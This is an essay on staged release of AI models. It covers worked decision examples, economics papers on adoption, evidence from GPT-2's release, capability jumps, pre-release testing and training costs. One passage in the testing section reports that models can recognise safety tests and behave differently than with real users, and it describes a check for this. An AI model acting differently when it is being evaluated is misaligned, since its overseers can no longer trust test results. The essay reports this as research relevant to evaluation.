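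False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. If the 70% test wrongly blocked one safe system in ten, waiting would be worth 52.2 instead of 59.4. If the test blocked more than about 27% of safe systems, waiting would be worse than releasing at once.

The example assumes that the early stage is neutral, which is rarely true. GPT-2's smaller versions were useful to researchers but could also be misused. A useful early stage makes up for part of the loss from delaying the full release, while a harmful one adds to it. The example also assumes that the developer can't repair a system that fails the test. If the developer could repair every harmful system for free, waiting for a perfect test would be worth 90.

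### Checking the premises

The assumption that a release can't be undone holds for published weights but less well for a model behind an API. Suppose that a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible loss would come during the waiting period, and that a developer that releases now learns by the end of that period whether the system is harmful. If the system is safe, society gets the full benefit of 100. If it is harmful, the developer withdraws it after a benefit of 10 and a loss of 30. Releasing now is then worth 76 on average, slightly more than the 72 from waiting for a perfect test. A developer that can undo a release may therefore do better to release the system now and monitor it.

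However, closing an API does not always undo the effects of a release. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. Withdrawing a model also does nothing for people who have already been defrauded with its help.

Delaying release to study a system is worthwhile only when the probability of harm falls within a certain range. With the 70% test, waiting beats immediate release once that probability exceeds about 7%. Below that, the benefits lost to the delay outweigh the harm it is expected to prevent. The critics who thought GPT-2 obviously harmless and the OpenAI staff who were unsure could therefore have accepted the same argument and still disagreed about the release. At the other extreme, a developer that is nearly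 certain a system is harmful has little to learn from waiting and should keep it private.

The information must also be able to change the decision. Suppose that an early stage raises the estimated probability of harm from 20% to 25%. Releasing after the delay would still be worth 90 − 75 = 15, which is more than the zero from not releasing, so the developer would release anyway and the finding would have no value. In this example, only evidence that pushes the estimate above 30% would stop a release. A developer can collect a lot of data about its users without finding such evidence.

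Even good evidence has no value to a developer that has already decided what to do. In the example, waiting and then releasing regardless is worth 30, which is 10 less than releasing now. If other people used a fixed delay to prepare, their preparations would have to reduce the possible loss from 300 to below 250 to make up for that difference.

In the example, with the 70% test and no danger of being overtaken, the developer could lose nearly a third of the benefit by waiting and still do better than by releasing immediately. But real delays can do serious harm. A system that finds security flaws, for example, cannot prevent a break-in that happens while its developer is still testing it.

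### Whose benefit, whose loss

These figures measure value to society, but the developer usually makes the decision. Suppose the developer receives the whole benefit as revenue and bears only a tenth of any loss. It then gains 70 by releasing a system it knows to be harmful, while society loses 200. No test could change its decision, so it has no selfish reason to wait for one, even though the option to wait is valuable to society.

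A company may also wait for reasons unrelated to safety. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can improve its product with either a cheap, easily reversed patch or an expensive "pivot", such as a new base model, that is harder to reverse. The product's technical quality and reputation drift unpredictably. The company observes both directly, while the public relies on the noisy test results the company publishes.

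In Buhai's model, the company does best by leaving the product alone until its condition reaches one of two thresholds, a lower one that triggers a patch and an upper one that triggers a pivot. Near each threshold, it openly and briefly stops publishing results so that new ones do not move public opinion while it decides. Buhai predicts that companies will publish less just before a major release and then put out a burst of information with it. Debt should have little effect on the timing of patches but may distort pivots, because a pivot is costly for a new owner to reverse.

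The model describes a firm's value and has no term for harm to outsiders. But it shows that even a company interested only in its own value might release in steps with pauses between them, so outsiders cannot infer from a pause that the company is checking for harm. Silence before a large release may suit the company, but it leaves outsiders with less information just when they might want to object.

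### When information comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. People become more confident that the technology is safe only as time passes without a disaster, no matter how many sectors use it.

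The best policy in this model is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Others follow as confidence grows, usually slowly at first and then faster. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, which improves by 2% a year. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

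A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that with fast growth most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little of them. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

The 40 and 60 years come from an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. The more useful lesson for staged release is how slow learning can be. On their figures, nine months without a disaster, roughly the length of GPT-2's release, would lower the estimated probability of one from 20% to 19.4%. If a danger takes decades to appear, a developer learns almost nothing from a few months without incident and has to look for the danger actively.

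Their recommendation also depends on someone being able to keep the technology out of particular sectors. They show that private firms adopt it too early when they bear only part of the damage, and suggest taxes, or a ban on its use in the most dangerous sectors until a certain date. A government could perhaps enforce such a ban on hospitals or banks, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

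### When a small test is enough

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can deliberately test a system on a limited number of users in the first of two periods, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it in the second. Testing on more users makes it more likely that the test reveals the harm, but each additional user helps less than the one before. In one version of the formula, testing on 1% of the population gives a 10% chance of learning about the harm, and testing on 25% gives a 50% chance.

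One paper finds that a limited test is best when full release is expected to do more harm than good but the system might still prove worth releasing. The test should be larger when the information it provides is more valuable, and smaller when the test is more harmful. If the expected benefit of full release exceeds the expected harm, the developer should skip the test and release to everyone.

By that rule, the developer in the worked example should release at once, since immediate release is worth 40 on average. The two analyses disagree because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can withdraw the system in the second period and end the harm, so a full release works as a very large test. They cover irreversible release as a special case by giving the second period no weight, but then the only choice is whether to approve or forbid the system, and learning has no value. Neither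 version of the model describes OpenAI's situation when it had published a small GPT-2 that it could not recall and was still deciding about a larger one.

Guerreiro and colleagues mainly study regulation. They assume that developers expect less harm than regulators do. A tax on actual harm then deters developers too little, because they expect to owe little. A tax on expected harm would have to depend on each developer's private beliefs, which developers could misreport to lower their tax. The regulator can avoid both problems by ordering a limited test and then approving or forbidding full release based on the results. In the model, this produces the best possible outcome.

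However, this outcome is best as judged by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, its excessive caution still counts as correct in the model. The paper's recommendation has also changed. In the 2023 version, the same economists found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and favoured combining tests with liability for harm.

### When only use reveals the harm

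In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) challenges the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms before they adopt it. He calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to the number of people using the technology.

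Releasing now can be better than going slowly if neither a laboratory nor a limited early stage can reveal the harm, because only a full release can produce the evidence the developer is waiting for. In the worked example, waiting is then worth 30 and releasing now is worth 40.

The reversal can go further when the developer can withdraw the system. Suppose the benefit of 100 and the possible loss of 300 recur in each of two equally important periods, and the probability of harm is 40%. Full release loses 20 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the system is harmful. If it is, the developer withdraws it. There is a 60% chance that it is not, in which case society gains 100 in the second period. The release is therefore worth −20 + 60 = 40 overall, even though the first period alone would not justify it.

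Gans compares the best first-period adoption rate with the best rate if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who, before learning more, expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
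| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

In Gans's model, the irreversible case with learning through use is the closest to an open-weight release. With the same two-period figures and a 30% probability of harm, an optimist who expected to learn nothing would release to everyone, but the prospect of learning reduces the best first step to about 58% of users. At a 35% probability, a pessimist who expected to learn nothing would release to nobody, but the prospect of learning raises the best first step to about 46%. Both results favor a staged release, but with a first stage much larger than a preview for a few dozen companies.

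Charlier makes a related point about genetically modified organisms in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*. If only an irreversible commitment can bring new information, the usual reason to avoid such commitments may disappear.

The value of a small stage therefore depends largely on how quickly information grows with the number of users. Releasing a system to 1% of users gives a 1% chance of discovering a harm in Gans's model, and a 10% chance in the version of Guerreiro and colleagues' formula described above. Neither figure comes from measurements of AI systems, and the right one probably varies with the harm. A few experts may be able to find out whether an AI model can break into computers, but they can't find out what happens to education when most students use it, because that depends on how teachers, students and employers respond to one another.

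Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for many products, including drugs, but doubts that they can capture such wider effects. In a 2024 commentary for Business & Finance, Gans recommended running small experiments while damage is still easy to limit, and working to make adoption easier to reverse. An AI developer can do something similar by opening a hosted model to the general public before publishing its weights.

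## What an early stage can reveal about the next

An early stage is worth the delay only if the developer learns from it about the version it is still holding back. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, the company and its partners studied what the models could do, how people used them, and how well defences worked, mainly programs that detect machine-written text. But each time OpenAI decided whether to release a larger version, the only evidence from public use came from smaller ones.

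Problems found in a small model will usually also appear in a larger one. If a small model can write passable propaganda, a larger model of the same design almost certainly can too, and a detector that misses the small model's text will probably miss the larger model's as well. Finding that a small model is harmless is less reliable evidence about the larger one, since the small model may be harmless only because it is weak. Early results therefore seldom justify continuing a release as strongly as they can justify stopping it.

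### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, showed people news stories written by GPT-2 and asked whether the stories were credible. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the stories and chosen which ones to show, as a small propaganda operation might. When the researchers compared chosen samples from different models, readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and stories from both larger models credible about 75% of the time, according to OpenAI's final report on the release.

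These figures overstate how credible the models' stories were, because somebody had already thrown out the worst ones. A spammer producing thousands of stories could not check each one. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a follow-up in which a program generated the stories and nobody selected them. Readers rated each story's clarity, accuracy and believability, which the researchers combined into a credibility score out of ten. The scores, which OpenAI published in November, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model.

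If OpenAI had been able to test only the two smaller models, extrapolation would have made the full model look more persuasive than readers found it. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters, slightly more than a doubling, added 0.65 to the score, and another doubling at that rate would have brought the full model to about 7.3. According to the closing report, the gain may have shrunk because larger models improved most in accuracy, while readers cared more about whether a story was believable and often noticed mistakes and explained them away.

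OpenAI's partnership agreements let the Cornell researchers test the full model before its release, so OpenAI did not have to extrapolate from the public versions. The finding that made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model came from those tests, and the public versions served mainly as a baseline.

Middlebury researchers successfully fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies. This result is a safer guide to larger models than a credibility score is, because a more capable model can usually learn at least as much from the same examples. Since users can fine-tune published weights, a developer also can't judge them only by how they behave on the day of release. Users can keep improving a model for years, whereas GPT-2's stages lasted about three months each.

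### Whether detectors kept up

OpenAI's simplest detector was a classifier that used the words and word pairs in a text to distinguish GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. Guessing would have been right half the time. The classifier was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's text and 74% on the largest model's. When GPT-2 chose only among the most likely next words, accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest model's text to 93% on the largest model's.

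The classifier was 97% accurate on output from the smallest model with the restricted choice of words, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time on output from the largest model without the restriction. A defender who tested only the first case would have overestimated how well the classifier would work against an adversary using the second. Part of the gap comes from the size of the model, and part comes from the restriction on word choice, which anyone with the weights can remove.

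OpenAI built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, another language model, to recognise the full GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy. Detectors trained on small models' text did worse on large models' text, while training on the larger models' output made detection more accurate and more robust. People who had only the early public versions were therefore poorly placed to prepare for the later ones. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in May by publishing sample outputs from all four model sizes, which let defenders train detectors on the full model's text without access to the model. Other developers could do the same with little effort.

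Detection accuracy of even 95% was too low to act on. Suppose that one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine text. Among 10,000 posts, it catches 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share would be 91%. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and had found that fine-tuning a model made its text still harder to detect.

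Defenders needed text from large models to work on detection, which was a reason to release the full model. That reason seems odd given that OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew. OpenAI also acknowledged that adversaries could use its published detector to practise evading detection.

### Watching for misuse

OpenAI monitored public online forums for misuse and found people discussing it, but no instances of it. Most of these people showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had died down by the May release. In its closing report, OpenAI attributed much of the discussion to the press coverage in February.

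This was decent evidence about amateurs, but skilled criminals and state agencies do not usually discuss their plans on public forums. The closing report conceded that monitoring could not rule out misuse by them, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

When a developer finds no misuse during an early stage, that can be weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose there is a 20% chance that amateurs are seriously misusing a model and a separate 20% chance that a state is. Monitoring would catch the amateurs 80% of the time and the state 5% of the time. If the developer finds nothing, its estimate for amateurs should fall to about 5%, but its estimate for the state should fall only to about 19%. Waiting another three months would hardly help, since the developer would be looking in the same places.

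A lack of misuse at one model size is also weak evidence that the next size will not be misused. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. A spammer who tried the small model and gave up might well try again with a better one. The developer of a hosted model can at least read users' requests, so it does not have to rely on what they choose to discuss in public.

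### When the next version jumps

A developer can extrapolate from a weaker version to a stronger one only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly. But researchers reported in 2022 that on certain tasks, including reasoning over several steps, language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale and then did far better, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. If a dangerous capability appeared this way, developers would get no warning from their experience with smaller versions.

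Critics replied in 2023 that the scoring method might have produced these jumps. If a task has ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of such tasks. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Gradual improvement on the steps can therefore make the score rise sharply. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), smoother measures removed the jump for some of the capabilities in the original work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains part of many reported jumps but that some are real, and it treats forecasting them from small models as an open problem.

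The scoring explanation is only partly reassuring, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An attack on a computer that fails at the ninth of ten steps may achieve nothing. Still, the explanation shows why it is useful for a developer to measure how often a weaker version gets through each step.

Capabilities can sometimes jump without a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that language models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. People using an early stage may therefore underestimate the version they already have until somebody finds a better way to use it.

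Ordinary test scores are easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a new model's results from those of older models plus a few of its own. For eight models released in early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5, the median error on the remaining tests was 6 to 12 points with one known score and 3 to 8 points with five. Because the method needs some results from the new model, it reduces the testing needed on the withheld version but doesn't eliminate it. Even when the median error is small, the method can also miss a large improvement on a single test.

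Anthropic encountered such a leap in the spring of 2026. Its researchers had written in March that its model Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times when the experiment was repeated. The researchers had not explicitly trained it for this and attributed the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Opus 4.6 was a separate model, not an earlier stage of Mythos Preview, but anyone who used its record to predict the newer model's abilities would have badly underestimated them.

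Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain was clear in exploiting flaws but less clear in finding them, because companies had also begun spending much more on the search. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had already shown sophisticated abilities throughout 2025, and that Opus 4.6 was itself a notable jump. Earlier models were thus a fair guide to the direction of progress but a poor one to its speed, and losing seven months matters a great deal to defenders who need time to repair software.

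Epoch AI also explains why some observers missed the leap. Models were already scoring near the maximum on several older tests, so those tests could not show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Other results came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. A developer that tests an unfinished model and then keeps training it also has the problem of extrapolating from those results to the later model.

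### Who should study the withheld version

If testing the stronger version of a system works better than extrapolating from the weaker one, someone outside the company should probably have access to the stronger version. In 2019 many AI researchers thought they were the obvious choice. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the University of Washington's text generator Grover, argued for this in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019).

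Zellers followed a practice from computer security, where researchers prepare defences by studying the attacks an adversary might use. The strongest generator is the most useful attack to study, and it can also become a strong detector. Grover could distinguish its own news stories from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, depending on what the adversary did. It detected 96% of GPT-2's stories without having been trained on any. Zellers thought a restricted interface would either fail to prevent misuse or obstruct research into defences, and so wanted researchers to have the weights.

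Zellers also thought the danger was limited for now, because machines still wrote long articles badly enough for readers and detectors to spot them, and a propagandist would need people to keep the text on message. The real danger would come from larger models that a well-funded adversary could train. OpenAI's detection results support part of this argument, since detectors did learn more from larger models. They also weaken it, because if the danger lies in models that do not exist yet, researchers who study the best current one have to extrapolate like everyone else.

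OpenAI's staff preferred to ask disinformation experts, rather than AI researchers, how people would use the model. The credibility survey and the Middlebury experiment were both useful.

Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a generator along with a detector would be safer than giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers would have let researchers study the machine guns to develop better defences, but would not have given them to everyone. Shevlane objected that studying how a weapon works does not always reveal how to defend against it. But Shevlane agreed with Zellers that OpenAI had involved too few outsiders. Far more of the people who could study a model, including social scientists, work outside any one company than inside it.

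Both views allow researchers to see the model early, and neither requires a developer to publish the full model for everyone. The dispute was over how many researchers should get access, how much access they should have, and who should choose them. The Grover team had shared its largest model with more than 30 research groups after checking each applicant, but Zellers acknowledged that this took a lot of time and that the team had made up the rules by itself. Zellers suggested that researchers might first examine a smaller model, and reviewers would then vote on whether to release the larger one.

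Four researchers at Stanford University worked out a fuller scheme. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a standing review board for research access, with members from universities, companies and civil society. It would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which questions most need study.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the type of access and amount of compute needed and how to manage the risks.
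3. At least three board members review it, one of them from the developer.
4. The board recommends that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal.
5. The developer decides and, if it approves, gives the researcher access.

Researchers could use a public early stage to get preliminary results on smaller models, which would strengthen their proposals for access to the next stage. The University of Washington team could also have argued to the board that it needed control over how GPT-2 chose its words. At the time, the team could only ask people at OpenAI.

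The board's weak point is that the developer makes the final decision. Liang and colleagues expected publicity to help, because everyone would know when a company had gone against the board's advice. They also thought that a board without developers might lose touch with practice and get little done. That is probably right for a voluntary scheme, but a company could still turn down the study it would find most embarrassing and accept some bad press. A board is also slow. Its members can weigh a proposal carefully when a model stays private for nine months, but they can hardly do so when stages are two weeks apart.

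### Testing before release

Stein-Perlman claimed that a careful developer gains little from staging, but set a high standard for being careful. Besides monitoring use, the developer would have to test the model hard enough to bring out any dangerous capabilities, leave a margin for error, and make the model's safeguards difficult to defeat. In the same post, Stein-Perlman doubted that any company yet did all of this well.

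On capabilities, the Mythos case partly supports the argument. Anthropic's own tests revealed the model's skill at exploiting flaws, which the public record of earlier models had not. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names that skill as one of the main reasons Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so good testing helped persuade the company to release in stages.

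Tests are less reliable for predicting how a model will behave in everyday use. Developers often write test prompts to be difficult or provocative, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that such prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with real users. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. A large difference suggests that the tests look artificial, but a small one is only weak evidence that they look realistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

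OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers took users' recent conversations with existing models, removed the last answer, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how common each would be. After release, they made the same measurements on real conversations. The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see any data from its release, according to The Decoder.

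For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Among behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent, the simulation was right about which way they would move in 92% of cases. A test built from difficult prompts was right in only 54%. The method worked worst when a model was using tools, because its behaviour depends on files and other programs that are hard to reproduce.

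This is strong evidence that testing can predict what happens in ordinary use, but it does not make earlier releases unnecessary. The conversations existed only because OpenAI had already released similar models to many people. A company releasing its first product would have no such conversations, and outside evaluators normally cannot see private ones. Sheahan and Carroll therefore examined whether public chat records could be used instead.

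A limited stage can also supply material for tests. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely once OpenAI put it back into use.

Rare requests are still easy to miss. A kind of request that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 12% chance of appearing in a sample of 1.3 million, and it could be the most damaging kind. People also tend to ask a model for what they think it can do. Someone who knew that Opus 4.6 could hardly ever write a working attack had little reason to keep asking for one, so a replay of old conversations would contain few such requests.

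## Why costly training makes staging workable

Studying a withheld model takes weeks or months, and the effort is wasted if somebody else publishes an equivalent model first. In the earlier worked example, with a test that caught 70% of harmful systems, waiting stopped being worthwhile once the chance of this passed about two in three. A developer can't choose that chance, but it depends heavily on what training costs. The argument has four premises:

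1. Capability rises with training compute, so a developer can make a series of weaker and stronger versions with one method.
2. Someone who has the paper and the code still does not have the trained model.
3. Few people can pay to train the strongest version.
4. A developer that withholds that version's weights therefore delays everyone else.

### Several versions from one method

OpenAI's four GPT-2 models shared a design, and the larger ones wrote better. Later families of models show the same pattern on harder work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared training compute with time horizon in Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On logarithmic scales the relationship was roughly a straight line, with about the same slope in both families.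 Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the time horizon by a similar factor, so a developer can choose roughly how big a step in capability to take.

The rule is less reliable across different model designs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later phases of training and applied them to a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Even where the rule holds, performance occasionally jumps unexpectedly as compute grows, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues write in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They defend training compute as a legal trigger for closer scrutiny of a model, but only as a first filter, because it does not track every risk or show precisely how harmful a model may be.

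A smaller version may also be too capable to serve as a cautious first stage. Developers now often distill small models from large ones, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. OpenAI's mini models often do worse, though, on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. A developer that releases the small model first should measure the gap between the two models on the capability it is worried about, because it can't infer that gap from their sizes.

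### What the paper leaves out

Shevlane describes a trained model, crudely, as the result of "code + data + compute". For GPT-2, code and data were weak barriers, but compute could not be downloaded. OpenAI had withheld its training code, but a student in Germany who tried to reproduce the largest model thought the published code was about 80% of what he needed. The data came from public web pages. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, describe assembling a similar collection by following links from the discussion site Reddit, without knowing exactly how OpenAI had filtered its own. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling did much of the work on that project, starting from the code for Grover.

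The more expensive a model is to train, the less a paper about it helps others reproduce it. Robin, the OpenAI employee quoted earlier, told Shevlane that models are "basically like compressed compute". GPT-3's design was so similar to GPT-2's that its method held few secrets, and compute was the scarcest ingredient. Robin contrasted it with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which relied more on clever algorithms. A paper about a system like that gives others much more of what they need to reproduce it. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

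Having both compute and code still doesn't guarantee success. The German student's model was much worse than GPT-2. Zellers, who had led the Grover project, thought the student had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important settings.

### What GPT-2 cost

The best-documented estimate of OpenAI's own cost comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried in 2026 to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* puts it at $43,000, for 32 of Google's AI chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. The German student valued the compute for his project at the same amount. Other estimates range from under $10,000 to $500,000, mostly because they cover different things.

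| What the estimate covers | Cost in 2019 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training run, by Karpathy's calculation | $43,000 |
| Cloud compute to reproduce the largest model, according to Shevlane | $25,000–50,000 |
| The German student's project | About $43,000 |
| One run with Gokaslan and colleagues' code | About $50,000 |
| Everything Gokaslan and colleagues used | $500,000 |
| A frugal run lasting over a month, as Gokaslan estimated | Under $10,000 |

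The $500,000 paid for ten models, at about $50,000 each. The team varied the method each time, and the first model turned out to be the best. In hindsight they needed only a tenth of the compute, but they could not have known that when they started. A team that already has a proven method avoids the cost of searching for one and pays for only one run.

Achieving the lowest figure takes longer, because cloud companies charge a premium for fast, convenient machines and a patient user saves money by doing the same calculations on slower ones. A month's delay would matter to a student with a deadline but probably not to a propagandist.

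Neither student project paid even the lower prices, because Google lent them the compute. Most individuals can't afford $43,000, but a large company can easily give that much away. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the barrier to entry was "realistically too low" for GPT-2 to suit staged release.

The third premise did not hold for GPT-2, since thousands of organisations could have afforded the training. Yet Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a similar model. The delay was due more to the work involved and other groups' willingness to hold back than to the price.

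### The step up to GPT-3

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute. That is about a hundred times the estimate for GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3 but offered access only through its API. Because OpenAI did not release the weights in stages, GPT-3 shows how well a high training cost protects a withheld model, not how well staging works.

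The German student, Connor Leahy, later helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried to reproduce GPT-3 and publish it. GPT-2 fitted on a single chip, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which Leahy said took five to ten good engineers. Google's chip-lending programme could not provide enough chips for long enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered hardware in return for help testing it. A worldwide chip shortage delayed delivery. In February 2022 EleutherAI published a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

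Shevlane calls this barrier a "compute moat". Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, had thought it was "tiny" and would last "a year, at best", but about two years passed before other developers released models of GPT-3's size. Meta offered one to approved researchers in May 2022, and an international group of researchers published another, BLOOM, that summer.

OpenAI kept control over how people used such a model for two years, partly because few other organisations could afford to train one and partly because those that did chose not to publish theirs. DeepMind, Huawei and several other companies had trained comparable models by early 2022 but kept them private. OpenAI's control ended when an organisation that could afford the training was also willing to publish its model.

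Robin expected the cost barrier to grow, reasoning that GPT-3 had already cost millions and that nobody could get an experiment costing billions "just as a favour from a cloud provider". Developing a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, several thousand times the cost of GPT-2. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those figures cover the whole company, including the cost of serving customers, not the development of a single model. But a rival would need more than the price of one final training run, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments.

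### How fast the barrier falls

The cost of reaching a given capability falls every year as chips get cheaper and developers use them better. Suppose it is C today and falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it will be C/gᵗ. An actor with a budget of b can afford it when C/gᵗ = b, which gives

t = ln(C/b) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a model costs $100 million today, an actor with $1 million can afford an equivalent after 4.2 years when g is 3, and after 2 years when g is 10.

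The delay grows only with the logarithm of the training cost, so each additional year requires a model that costs g times as much. At g = 10, a developer would have to spend $1 billion instead of $100 million to keep the same actor out for three years instead of two.

The formula gives the date when an actor can afford to start. The actor may first need time to work out the recipe, and a large training run might then take three months. But growing budgets shorten the wait. If the actor's $1 million doubles every year, the wait at g = 3 drops from 4.2 years to 2.6.

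Older measurements mostly put g at three or four. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the 2020 price, which is a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year.

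GPT-2 has the longest record of falling training costs of any language model. In January 2026 Karpathy spent about three hours and $73 training a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold since 2019, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data, and thinks an even larger reduction is possible. A week later, the leaderboard for nanochat, his open-source project, listed a training time of two and three-quarter hours.

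Other estimates cover only the compute a given capability requires, not the price of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of about 3 each year, while computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.3. Together these reduce the cost by a factor of 3.9 a year, which would shorten the 4.2-year wait to 3.4 years.

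Recent estimates are higher and much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a weighted average of about 60×, although the median of the same estimates is 16×. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still gave a range of 3× to 60×.

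| What became cheaper | Fall per year | Wait if the model costs 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's test scores, 2019–2026 (cost) | 2.5× | 5.0 years |
| GPT-3's performance, 2020–2022 (cost) | 3.2× | 4.0 years |
| Classifying ImageNet, 2017–2021 (cost) | 3.8× | 3.5 years |
| Language models, Epoch AI's best guess (compute) | 10× | 2.0 years |
| Language models, MIRI's median (compute) | 16× | 1.7 years |
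| Language models, MIRI's weighted average (compute) | 60× | 1.1 years |

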